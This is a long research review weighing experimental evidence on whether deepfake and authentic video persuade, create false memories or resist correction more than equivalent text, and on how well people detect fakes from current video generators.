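Video's advantage over text in belief would move a person from the middle of a bell curve past about 10 in every 100 others, while its advantage in agreement would move them past 3 or 4. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the advantage in belief is very likely at least 0.23 SD and the advantage in agreement is very likely no more than 0.16 SD. Across individual clips, video's largest gain in agreement was smaller than its smallest gain in belief. The clip results separate this clearly partly because the statistical method pulls each clip's estimate towards the average.

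The contrast makes sense because footage can show that someone said something without showing that they were right. A clip of Bernie Sanders calling for free college tuition is good evidence that he called for it, but not that free tuition is fair or affordable. On those questions, viewers have only his arguments, which are also in the transcript. Wittenberg and colleagues also point to research in which people judged information to be truer when it was easier to take in. This effect could make video more convincing about what happened while doing little to change someone's position on a polarised issue.

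This explanation suggests an exception for scandals, where the event itself is the reason to change one's mind. If Anna Holt really promised donors the hospital, a voter who cares about the hospital needs no further argument. Anything that makes more people believe the story should then lose Holt more supporters, so experiments with policy advertisements may understate what video adds to a smear. This fits Dan's finding that fake videos hurt a politician's reputation while text-only fakes did not. It also fits the results for the invented Warren scandals, where people believed video and headline about equally and the two did similar damage. But belief isn't always necessary, since PsyPost describes deepfakes that damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake.

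Wittenberg and colleagues call video's persuasive advantage "minimal", and it is in absolute terms, but it looks bigger relative to the effect of the transcripts. The advertisement transcripts shifted agreement by 0.07 SD, and video added another 0.08, roughly doubling the effect. For the COVID-19 clips, video increased the transcript's effect by about four fifths. A campaign that could get as many people to watch a video as to read a text would have a good reason to choose video. These ratios probably overstate video's advantage over text, though, because a transcript is a weak form of written persuasion.

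Video's advantage in winning agreement hardly varied with age, party, political knowledge, digital literacy or how much people tend to think things over. None of these is a measure of how much someone cares about the topic, which was what mattered in the Indian experiment with WhatsApp messages. Video's advantage was also much the same for the COVID-19 clips that had little political content, such as a demonstration of handwashing.

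*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes recent large studies of political messages as finding "small persuasive bonuses" for video. Even a small advantage could matter if video's effects lasted longer than text's. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, Wittenberg questioned people again several days later and found that both videos and texts still had an effect.

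It is less certain that these numbers apply to deepfakes. According to Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026), deepfakes shifted the opinions of American voters as much as authentic videos did, and most people failed to recognise them. If that is right, a good deepfake should have roughly the same small advantage over a transcript as authentic video. But this is an inference, because the study compared deepfakes with authentic video, not with text.

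### When length looks like medium

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested whether an AI-generated video works better than text in research on foreign policy opinion. In such research, people often read a vignette, a few sentences describing a situation such as a border crisis, and then say what their government should do. The researchers preregistered the experiment (recorded their plan beforehand) and compared four versions: a video, a long text with AI-generated images, a similar long text without images, and a short vignette.

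The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. The researchers had expected the video to stir the strongest feelings and shift policy preferences the most. All three long versions beat the short vignette on every measure except attentiveness.

People didn't need pictures to respond as they did to the video, because the plain long text had the same effect. They needed more of the story than the short vignette gave them, or perhaps just more time with it. If the researchers had tested only the video and the vignette, the obvious comparison in a field that normally uses vignettes, they could easily have credited the moving pictures for the video's larger effect.

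The experiment on belief by Hwang and colleagues has the same problem, because the people who got the deepfake also received more material. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake by comparing a ten-second clip with a full article and concluding that video is less persuasive.

Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that long text and video are equally effective, and a marginal lead for text with images is weak evidence. The experiment also tests immersion more than deception. People who read or watch a survey scenario usually have no reason to think it is news, whereas much of a forged video's effect comes from people believing it records something real.

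One health trial seems to favour video. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* describes the trial, which tested personalised advice on preventing obesity for Dutch adults. Compared with a control group, people who got the video version ended with a lower body mass index and ate fewer calories. People who got the text version differed from the control group only in eating fewer calories. Neither version made people more active. The researchers concluded that video was more effective.

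That conclusion goes further than those comparisons allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the video lowered body mass index by 0.3 and the text by 0.2, each with a margin of error of 0.25. Only the video would count as having an effect, yet the two would differ by just 0.1. To show that video beats text, researchers have to compare the two groups with each other. Participants did rate the video as more useful, which might help keep people in a long programme.

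Other health studies, however, have found smaller effects for video than for text, according to the review *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*. The review suggests that readers have to keep imagining what the text describes, while viewers can watch with little mental effort. That ease may also lead viewers to think less about the message, though writers who fear deepfakes treat it as video's strength.

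### Homemade deepfakes of Irish politicians

Murphy and colleagues tested fake scandals, where belief should matter most. An undergraduate made their deepfakes of Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Each of the 443 participants first got a true story about Prime Minister Micheál Martin visiting Gaza. Then they got a fake story about either Harris or McDonald, as text, audio or video, and a true story about the other one. Each of these two politicians therefore had a comparison group that had seen only true news about them. After every story, participants said whether they remembered the event, what they thought of the politician and whether they would vote for them.

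False memories were more common with deepfakes, at 14% for audio or video against 6% for text. Hedrih says the figure rose to 25% when the student had used a paid service that produced a better video. Hedrih doesn't say whether these percentages cover one story or both, but the 25% is probably about the Harris story, because the paid service comes up elsewhere only in connection with Harris.

The effect on voting depended on the politician:

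- **Harris:** the paid-service video reduced people's willingness to vote for him by 23%, and the audio reduced it by 31%, according to Hedrih. Murphy and colleagues' own summary puts the largest drop at 20%, so the exact size is uncertain.
- **McDonald:** the deepfakes had no effect on willingness to vote for her.

Hedrih gives no voting figure for the text version.

Small groups may help explain why Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes had no consistent advantage, despite a jump from 6% to 25%. With two stories and three or four formats, each combination would have had only about 55 to 75 people. At that size, the gap between 6% and 14% is about five people and could easily be chance. The gap between 6% and 25% is harder to dismiss. It gives some support to the idea that better fakes create more false memories, though this may hold for only one script about one politician.

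The effects on memory and voting intention also differed. The paid-service video created the most false memories, but the reported drop in support for Harris was larger after the audio. If false memories had caused the drop, it should have been larger after the video. With groups this small, the mismatch could also be due to chance. Wittenberg and colleagues note that people tend to have firmer views about candidates than about policies, and perhaps most participants had already made up their minds about McDonald.

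A larger study from the same university found no such advantage for deepfakes. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* describes an experiment in which Murphy's team showed more than 2,000 people fake stories in which Harris, McDonald or Martin said something damaging about housing. About 23% of people who watched a deepfake "remembered" the story, against 22% of those who read it. If roughly half of the participants saw each format, the true gap is probably no more than about five points.

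Willingness to vote for the politician fell more after the written story (13%) than after the deepfake (4%). The Journal gives no margin of error, so the difference could be partly due to chance. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a fake video does far more damage than the same story in writing. It also comes from more than four times as many people as the first study.

### Remembering films that nobody made

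Murphy and colleagues (2023) also compared false memories from deepfakes and text, but used nonpolitical material about films. Each of the 436 participants saw two fake remakes, and the table shows how many claimed to remember each one.

| Fake remake | With deepfake clip | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* with Charlize Theron | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* with Chris Pratt | 42% | 44% |
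| *The Matrix* with Will Smith | 39% | 45% |
| *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 40% | 39% |

None of the differences between formats was statistically significant, while the differences between films were large. The percentages are high partly because the researchers counted anyone who said they had heard of the remake, even if they hadn't seen it. Still, 41% of those who "remembered" the nonexistent *Captain Marvel* remake thought it was better than the original.

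Murphy and colleagues explain text's strength with a theory called source monitoring, which holds that people infer where a mental picture came from using clues such as how vivid and detailed it is. Sometimes they mistake something they imagined for something they saw. Readers have to imagine a scene that viewers are simply shown, and that effort may leave a mental picture that later feels like a memory. In an older experiment that Murphy and colleagues cite, researchers tried to convince people that they had taken a hot-air balloon ride as children. A false written account worked on 80% of people, and a doctored photograph worked on 50%.

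After the memory questions, the researchers told people that some of the films might be fake and asked them to rate how likely each was to be real, from 0 to 100. Seeing a clip raised the score for real remakes from 62 to 71 but barely changed the score for fake ones, which was 30 without a clip and 29 with one.

This is a reason to be cautious about applying Wittenberg and colleagues' belief results to deepfakes, since their clips were all authentic. Part of video's advantage may come from details that a fake gets wrong. But the participants had just learned that they might have seen doctored videos, so they had a reason to look for flaws, which someone scrolling through a feed may not do.

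### Stronger feelings

Video may affect people through their emotions in ways that questions about belief and memory don't measure. This would be consistent with Kang and Valadez's meta-analysis of deepfake experiments, which found heightened emotions. Kang thinks that a familiar face talking about a pressing issue gives viewers a feeling of presence, which both health campaigns and fraudsters could use.

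The meta-analysis can't show whether those emotions changed anyone's attitudes, because its three outcomes were credibility, emotions and willingness to share. In UT San Antonio's *Feeling more and believing less*, Kang says researchers still need to study how deepfakes affect voting, activism and financial decisions.

Another problem is that the experiments used different control conditions. According to UT San Antonio, the heightened emotion is relative to "traditional videos or text". If half of the experiments compared a deepfake with text and found a gap in emotion of 0.4 SD, while the other half compared it with genuine video and found no gap, the average gap would be 0.2 SD. That would make deepfakes seem especially moving, even though the experiments showed only that video moves people more than text. Kang and Valadez did examine whether the type of control made a difference, but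 the overall result combines both comparisons.

Deepfakes may not be more moving than genuine footage. *Detecting deepfakes through emotion* used software to analyse facial expressions and found that people in face-swap deepfakes generally showed less emotion, including less negative emotion, than in the authentic versions. Swapping a face may therefore weaken the anger or fear a forger wants it to show. The finding applies only to face-swaps, and a deepfake can also upset people through what the person says.

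*Let's Get Reel* is better evidence on whether feelings change opinions, because it measured both. The long versions produced stronger feelings and larger shifts in policy preferences than the short vignette, as one would expect if emotion helps to persuade. But the video didn't produce stronger feelings than the long text. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, up to half of video's persuasive effect came from something other than the information in it. That could be emotion, a speaker's charm or the music, and the design can't separate them.

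Almost all of this evidence concerns what people say in surveys. The review by Ching and colleagues found no deepfake study that measured real-life behaviour, and hardly any that asked about intentions other than sharing. Attitude change may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which tested conversations with AI, found no correlation between how far an approach changed attitudes and how far it changed behaviour. In its second study, the amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.85, where 1 is perfect) but not with behaviour (−0.16). Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. If the same holds for recordings, video could be slightly better than text at changing attitudes and much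 better, or no better, at changing behaviour.

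## Will more realistic fakes overturn the earlier findings?

Several of the experiments that found no advantage for deepfakes over text used fakes that are now years old. Barari and colleagues, for example, tested their invented Warren scandals in autumn 2020. Viewers may have trusted the video no more than a headline because they could see or hear that something was wrong with it. A more realistic fake might have been much more convincing.

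Some of the older evidence supports this objection. Groh and colleagues describe research in which a deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than the text alone. Viewers also found the deepfake less credible than the real video it was made from, and some cited unnatural mouth movements. But others thought the speech itself was unrealistic, which better software would not have fixed.

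### More channels, more clues

In 2024, Groh and colleagues published the final version of their study of political speeches, which included five experiments and 2,215 recruited participants. The more people could see and hear, the better they distinguished real speeches from fabricated ones.

| Share sorted correctly | Fakes with actors' voices | Fakes with synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
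| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People reading a transcript can judge only whether Biden or Trump would say such a thing, and they did little better than guessing. Audio gives a forger the accent, rhythm and breathing to get right as well, and video adds mouth movements that have to match the words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people would detect a fake video from its words, 30% from the voice and 30% from the face, each independently of the others. Then 80% × 70% × 70%, or about 39%, of viewers would notice nothing wrong, and the other 61% would detect the fake. If the forger perfected the voice and the face, only the 20% who doubt the words would detect it, the same share as among people who read only the transcript.

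The extra channels also helped people recognise genuine speeches as genuine. That fits Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that people believe authentic video more than a transcript.

Synthetic voices took away some of the clues. In a direct comparison, people caught 83% of deepfakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a synthetic voice trained on the president's own. The table shows a wider gap for audio, but its two columns aren't strictly comparable because the people who heard the actors also learned after each answer whether they had been right.

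Groh and colleagues argue that the flaws in their deepfakes can't have been obvious, because people missed more than a quarter of those with synthetic voices. That is a reasonable defence of their 2023 fakes, but it doesn't show what happens when the flaws disappear. Another of their experiments gives a hint. They paired genuine footage of the presidents with either the president's own voice or an actor's. People recognised an actor's voice about 85% of the time from the sound alone, but only about 75% of the time when they also saw the footage, so flawless pictures made a false voice more believable.

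In the last experiment, the researchers asked people what came to mind, without mentioning fakes. People voiced suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos, 13% of the fake audio clips and 7% of the fake transcripts. So the extra clues help even people who aren't looking for them, but people voiced no suspicion about most of the deepfakes.

Other researchers have mostly found lower accuracy. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The preprint, *As good as chance*, gives average accuracies of 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for still images and 52% for text. Guessing would score 50%, which is within the margin of error for all four. But the margins are wide (from 38% to 83% for audio), so we can't conclude from these averages that people are guessing, or tell which medium is easiest to judge.

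More recent research suggests that movement helps people spot fakes. In a 2026 University of Florida study, people did no better than chance at spotting fake faces in photographs, but they judged about two thirds of the videos correctly. About 1,900 people took part in the video test, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*.

### What visible flaws cost

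People can fail to identify a fake and still not fully believe it, so *Is Seeing Believing?* measured how flaws affect credibility. Its three experiments, run in 2023 with about 350 Americans each, used a lecture on viruses by an unknown presenter.

In the first, a ghostly double image lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. In the second, a fainter double image, an echo and a one-second sound delay were each compared with the unaltered video, and none detectably lowered credibility. In the third, which used deepfakes, a synthetic face or voice alone made no detectable difference, but the two together lowered credibility by about half a standard deviation.

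Of the people who saw that last version, 54% thought someone had digitally altered it, compared with 14% of those who saw the original. People who suspected tampering found the video less credible, though some may have disbelieved it first and then looked for a reason.

These fakes were poor by current standards. The researchers animated a portrait only 256 pixels wide and pasted it into the footage. Viewers still rated the full deepfake 5.64 out of 7, perhaps because few people have reason to doubt a lecture about measles.

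### Fakes from current generators

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer fakes are harder to spot. The study mixed clips from seven recent video generators with fakes from two existing collections, most of them made by swapping or animating faces. Volunteers, mainly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of people speaking. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the existing collections but only 52.6% of the new ones. They recognised real clips about equally well in all three sets, so the difference must come from the fakes.

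The share of fakes that people catch has to be compared with the share of real clips they wrongly call fake, because someone who calls every clip fake will catch all the fakes. When one generator, LTX 2.3, worked from a frame of real footage, people called 25.2% of its clips fake and 24.0% of the real ones. In this test, which used silent five-second clips, people could hardly tell its clips from real footage.

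Some new generators fool people more often than others. People recognized about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6 as fake, but fewer than half of those from Google's Veo 3.1.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines fake footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The researchers gave each generator the first frame of a real clip and had it generate the rest. Their 20 reviewers flagged as fake 52.9% of the clips from commercial generators, and only 40.7% of those from the most deceptive one, Seedance 2.0. For 633 of the fakes, all five people who judged the clip thought it was real.

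Everyday scenes give similar results. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults silent clips of things like cooking, glaciers and cats (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and the rest were real. People classified 62.5% correctly. The best quarter of participants got 82% right, so many of the fakes must still have contained clues. The worst quarter got 45% right, although they had expected to get 59%.

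In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) had 87 people judge 36 silent clips, and they recognised only 43% of the fakes that Veo 3 had made from a written description. Runway, which makes a video generator, got comparable results when it tested its own product. According to TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality*, people did best on clips with faces, hands or actions, but even then were right only 58–65% of the time.

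The table compares how often people called fakes and real clips fake. If people can't tell them apart at all, the gap is zero.

| Fakes tested | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, actors' voices, with sound | 83% | 14% | 69 |
| Groh and colleagues, synthetic voices, with sound | 72% | 14% | 58 |
| Shykula and colleagues, the two existing collections | 75% and 70% | 25% and 27% | 50 and 43 |
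| Shykula and colleagues, seven recent generators | 53% | 24% | 29 |
| Liang and colleagues, commercial generators | 53% | 23% | 30 |
| Xue and colleagues | 62% | 37% | 25 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 only | 43% | 36% | 7 |

The drop from the top of the table to the bottom exaggerates the progress, because most of the newer tests had no sound. Groh and colleagues found that people were much better at judging speeches with sound than without. The Veo 3 figure also covers only six clips. But when Shykula and colleagues showed old and new fakes to the same people under the same conditions, the gap still shrank by more than a third.

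Results about a particular generator also go out of date quickly. Sarfraz and colleagues used an earlier version of LTX to animate still pictures, and people recognised 79% of those clips. The 25% for LTX 2.3 came from different material, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but few people would have predicted the second from the first.

### The ceiling

None of these tests of current generators included a text version. They show that fakes have become harder to detect, but not whether people now believe them more than the same story in writing. To judge that, we have to combine these tests with older results.

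Suppose a fake is so good that a viewer can't tell it from a genuine recording of the same scene. The viewer should then believe and feel whatever they would have believed and felt after watching the genuine recording. Better technology can't increase the effect any further, because no flaws remain to remove. Authentic video therefore sets a ceiling for fakes of the same scene:

lead of fake video over text = lead of authentic video over text − cost of the flaws

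Wittenberg and colleagues found that authentic video scored 0.26 to 0.28 SD higher than transcripts on belief that the event happened and 0.08 to 0.11 SD higher on agreement with the message. Judging roughly from the deepfake in *Is Seeing Believing?*, flaws can lower a video's credibility by about 0.5 SD. A fake that flawed would be about 0.2 SD less believable than a transcript, while a flawless one would be nearly 0.3 SD more believable. Somewhere between the two, video and text would do equally well, as they did in the Warren experiment.

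This sum mixes two measures of belief, and the penalty comes from a single lecture, so the exact numbers don't matter much. But it shows how the earlier findings of no effect could hold for the fakes of their time but not for today's. It also suggests that better fakes will change the results for belief more than those for persuasion, where even authentic video is only slightly more persuasive than text, except perhaps for scandals.

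The small Irish experiment reported by Hedrih points the same way, since the better video from a paid service created the most false memories.

More realism can only make a fake more effective where people might be deceived. In *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people watched a deepfake of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie telling their life story, or read the same story as text. The readers were more absorbed and more persuaded. Presumably nobody thought Einstein or Curie had really recorded the video, so a more lifelike face might not have changed the results much.

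Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) tested whether fakes have already reached the ceiling. Their paper, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, is the full report of the Utah Valley University study on deepfakes and voters. The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented measure for federal housing assistance. Each then watched one of four videos, real or fake, for or against the measure, and answered again.

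To make the fakes, the team filmed two researchers reading the same script and used AI to give one of them the other's face and voice. This took a weekend on an old laptop, according to TechBuzz News (2026). Of the people who saw a fake, 58.7% thought it was real, 16.4% identified it as a deepfake and the rest were unsure. Viewers were no better at recognising the real videos as authentic, doing so only 50% of the time, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026).

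Amacher and colleagues found no significant difference in opinion change between real and fake videos, and concluded that deepfakes influence voters just as effectively. Their method can't quite support that conclusion, because it ignored the direction of each change. If one person's support rose by one point and another's fell by one point, the average change would be one point rather than zero. People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, so even a video that persuaded nobody would seem to change opinions. Because everyone watched a video, we can't tell whether the real and fake versions were equally persuasive or equally ineffective.

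The fakes were also easier to pass off as real because viewers didn't know how either researcher should look or sound. A fake of a well-known politician has to match a face and voice that viewers remember. The study is good evidence that cheaply made fakes of strangers can pass as real, but much weaker evidence about persuasion. Clones of familiar voices may already be nearly as convincing as they can get, since listeners in an experiment cited by Sarfraz and colleagues mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

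### Scenes that nobody filmed

The ceiling applies when a fake is compared with a genuine recording of the same scene. But a forger can choose a scene that nobody would normally film. If Anna Holt had really promised donors the hospital, she would have made sure no camera was running, and her opponents would have only rumours. A video of the promise would probably add far more to those rumours than a clip of Bernie Sanders adds to a transcript of views he repeats all the time. The figures from Wittenberg and colleagues may therefore be too low for this kind of fake.

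But people may wonder how anyone got such footage, as they may have with the false story that a missile had struck flight MH370.

The ceiling can also fall as people learn what AI can do. Suppose a voter gives the story about Holt a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. If faking video is hard, the voter might consider a clip of it 50 times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. The clip then raises the odds to 50 to 9, or about 85%. Once the voter knows that anyone could have made the clip, it might seem only twice as likely to appear if the story is true. The odds are then 2 to 9, or about 18%, and the video is little stronger evidence than a written claim.

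Real people may not adjust this much, but they do seem to adjust somewhat. In the last experiment by Groh and colleagues, seeing an obvious deepfake at the start made people 6 percentage points more suspicious of genuine speeches and didn't clearly help them catch the fabricated ones. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people recognised only about 48% of real nature clips as real. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked viewers' eyes and concluded that people watch differently once they know videos can be fake. The International Panel on the Information Environment also reports growing scepticism towards visual fakes.

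Most of this distrust appeared after someone had raised the possibility of fakes. When Groh and colleagues didn't mention fakes in their question, people voiced suspicion about only 6% of real videos with sound. If people scrolling through a feed are equally trusting, the ceiling may not have moved much since Wittenberg and colleagues measured it in spring 2021. It would be lower for a clip shown with several comments calling it AI.

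## Fakes that influence people who know they are fake

Several experiments have found that fake videos keep some of their influence on people who have learned or guessed that the videos are fake. It is much less clear that fake videos keep more of their influence than text does.

### A confession labelled as fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. The researchers ran them partly because laws such as the European Union's AI Act rely on labels. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Carter was fictional, and the researchers made the video by swapping one actor's face for another's. In the third, people in Britain watched an AI-generated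 vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

Some participants first read a specific warning that someone had identified the video as a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Control groups in the first two experiments watched a genuine recording in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", and explained their answers. The table shows the share who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

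| | Fake, no warning | Fake, general warning | Fake, specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | not tested | not tested | 53% | 12% |
| Second experiment | 86% | 63% | 47% | 10% |
| Third experiment | 88% | not tested | 56% | not tested |

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed slightly over 60% of the video's effect. The average guilt rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific one and −0.29 in the control group. About half of the viewers who got this warning still relied on the confession.

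Among people who got a warning and thought the video was a deepfake, 54% still relied on it in the first experiment, 45% in the second and 50% in the third.

Some of them may have been reasoning sensibly, because the researchers grouped together viewers who said the confession was "maybe", "probably" or "definitely" a deepfake. Suppose a viewer is 60% sure that it is fake. If it is genuine, Carter is guilty. If it is fake, Carter could still be guilty, and the viewer might put the chance at 50%. The overall chance that Carter is guilty is then 40% plus half of 60%, or 70%, so "maybe yes" is a fair answer.

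Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation. Participants were judging a fictional man from a fake made for the study, and some may have treated him like a film character, whom viewers call guilty of murder even though they know the murder was staged. The researchers saw no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but they can't rule it out.

The researchers may also have inflated the result by excluding anyone who couldn't say where Carter had hidden the money. This probably removed some viewers who stopped listening after reading that the video was fake.

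In the third experiment, only 20% of the warned viewers who recognised the deepfake cited the warning as a reason, while 80% cited something in the video, such as a visual flaw. As generators improve and the flaws disappear, viewers may have less reason to accept a correct warning.

When the researchers falsely attached the specific warning to the genuine video of Carter's confession, the share of people relying on the video also fell, from 90% to 66%.

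### Discrediting the witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger follow-up experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a report of a hit-and-run accident that did not name the driver. Most of them then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a supposed witness accused a local politician, Christian Whittaker, of being the driver. About half of these viewers first read a warning that the clip was a suspected deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

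The warning made people less sure that Whittaker was guilty, but they were still more sure than people who had read only the report. In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The clip had its strongest effect with the flattering introduction and no warning. The warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of that effect.

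In the first experiment, the team gave the witness an Indian accent to make her seem less credible, since earlier research had found prejudice against foreign accents. Instead, participants judged this version more reliable than the British-accented one and less likely to be fake. Spearing and colleagues suspect that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well.

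The accusation may have kept influencing people because the story had no other suspect. When a correction discredits the only explanation people have for an event, they may keep relying on it anyway. That could happen just as easily with a written accusation, but neither experiment included one, so they can't show whether video made the accusation harder to dismiss.

### Doubt without a warning

People can also doubt a fake without any warning. In the experiment for *Beyond Credibility*, Austrians saw a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One version was a genuine interview with an accurate caption. The other three had a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine:

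- **Out-of-context video:** the genuine interview, unaltered.
- **Cheapfake:** the interview with her words from other interviews spliced in.
- **Deepfake:** the interview with an imitator speaking the false claim and an app matching von der Leyen's lips to it.

The table shows how each fake differed from the genuine version, in standard deviations.

| | Out-of-context video | Cheapfake | Deepfake |
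|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the post | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.63 |
| Belief that she favours Christian refugees | +0.23 | +0.44 | +0.30 |
| Her perceived integrity | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.30 |

Although people found the deepfake the least credible version, only the deepfake detectably damaged von der Leyen's reputation. Both the deepfake and the cheapfake detectably increased the false belief, and the researchers found no sign that the belief depended on how credible people thought the post was.

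The change in belief was modest. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the false claim was 3.5 after the genuine interview and 4.0, the midpoint, after the deepfake. The question also nearly repeated the claim in the post, so some people may have been reporting what they had just heard.

The out-of-context version is the closest this experiment came to a text version, because the lie appeared only in its caption. Its effect on the false belief could be due to chance. But the deepfake's effect was only about 0.07 SD larger, and that difference could easily be due to chance too. So the experiment doesn't show that hearing von der Leyen make the claim misled people more than reading it in a caption.

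In 2021, Hameleers and three colleagues ran a week-long experiment with American and Dutch adults to test how long such damage lasts (*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, 2026). In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate politician Sybrand Buma gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

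In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that people thought less of the politicians after watching the fakes, even though they found both far less believable than genuine speeches. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already thought badly of them. Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, although they found it no more believable.

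Fact-checks shown straight after the videos reduced belief further but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, however. If that is typical, a fake that few people believe would do most of its political harm in the last days before a vote. Petrova gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell whether even that harm would be large. The researchers compared the fakes with genuine speeches, not with fake text, so a made-up quotation in a newspaper might have hurt Pelosi just as much.

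In the first Irish experiment by Murphy and colleagues, some versions of the fake stories reduced support for Simon Harris, even though Hedrih reports that between 76% and 78% of participants identified the stories as fake. These participants may not have known the stories were fake when they were influenced, because they rated the politicians straight after each story, before anyone asked them about fakes. Many may have believed the story at first and become suspicious only later. A third of participants also called a true story fake.

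### Written lies survive corrections too

Psychologists have found the same pattern with written falsehoods, which keep shaping people's judgements after a correction. They call this the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which people read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. They later read that there was no evidence against the company, but they still tend to agree that it should take responsibility.

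A correction usually reduces people's reliance on a falsehood, but often leaves it higher than in people who never read the falsehood, according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that this lingering influence can persist even in people who remember the correction or were warned about the effect beforehand. Clark and Lewandowsky found something very similar with video, so their result alone is no reason to fear video more than text.

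AI-written text can also influence people who have been warned about its source. In two experiments in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, discrediting the source in advance didn't significantly reduce people's reliance on a misleading AI-written article, but a correction afterwards did in the second experiment.

Corrections can work well on video too. In *Identifying the Cognitive and Affective Dynamics of Correcting Climate Misinformation*, Göbel, Huff and colleagues ran an 879-person experiment using an AI-generated video that claimed volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than humans do. In their preliminary results, corrections reduced reliance on the claim by 0.83 standard deviations. Corrections that supplied another explanation worked better than simple retractions, which fits the idea that people hold on to falsehoods to fill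 a gap in their understanding.

Written accusations against a person may be easier to undo than other written falsehoods. In *Did he or didn't he?*, researchers gave people 27 statements about a man called John, including a damaging one, such as a claim that he'd had an affair with his best friend's wife. They retracted the damaging statement for some participants. Across three experiments, they found only mixed evidence that a retracted claim still affected people's impression of John.

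Spearing and colleagues were therefore somewhat surprised that the accusation against Whittaker remained so influential. Accusations may keep their influence longer on video, but the contrast could equally be due to Whittaker being the only suspect in an unsolved crime, while the claim about John was one statement among many.

### Correcting the same lie as text and as video

To find out whether fake video keeps more of its influence than fake text after people learn it is false, researchers have to present the same falsehood as text to some people and as video to others, then correct it for part of each group. They also have to distinguish the amount of influence that remains from the share that remains. In an invented example, a fake video lowers support for Anna Holt by 10 points, the written story lowers it by 6, and a correction removes half of each effect. The video's remaining effect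 is larger, 5 points against 3, but only because its initial effect was larger.

In *Investigating Correction Effects of Different Modalities for Misinformation about COVID-19*, Tseng, Bi and colleagues (2022) gave 210 people the false claim that eating bananas prevents COVID-19, as text, a picture or a video, and then a correction in one of the same three formats. People found the correction more credible than the false claim in every combination of formats.

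One result suggests that the video falsehood was harder to correct than the written one. The researchers asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how willing they were to act on the falsehood and, later, on the correction. A video correction scored 1.31 points higher than the written falsehood but only 0.42 points higher than the video one.

However, Tseng and colleagues never asked people again whether they believed the claim about bananas. The smaller gap might mean only that the false video scored higher at the start, or that people were less impressed by a second video. The two groups also had only 25 and 20 people.

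In Dan's experiment, fake videos did harm that text-only fakes did not, and fact-checks reduced that harm. Any damage left after a fact-check would therefore be greater for video, but the text did so little damage that the comparison can't show whether damage from text would be easier to undo. Hameleers and van der Meer found that fact-checks lowered credibility by about the same amount in every format, but people can find a story less credible and still be influenced by it.

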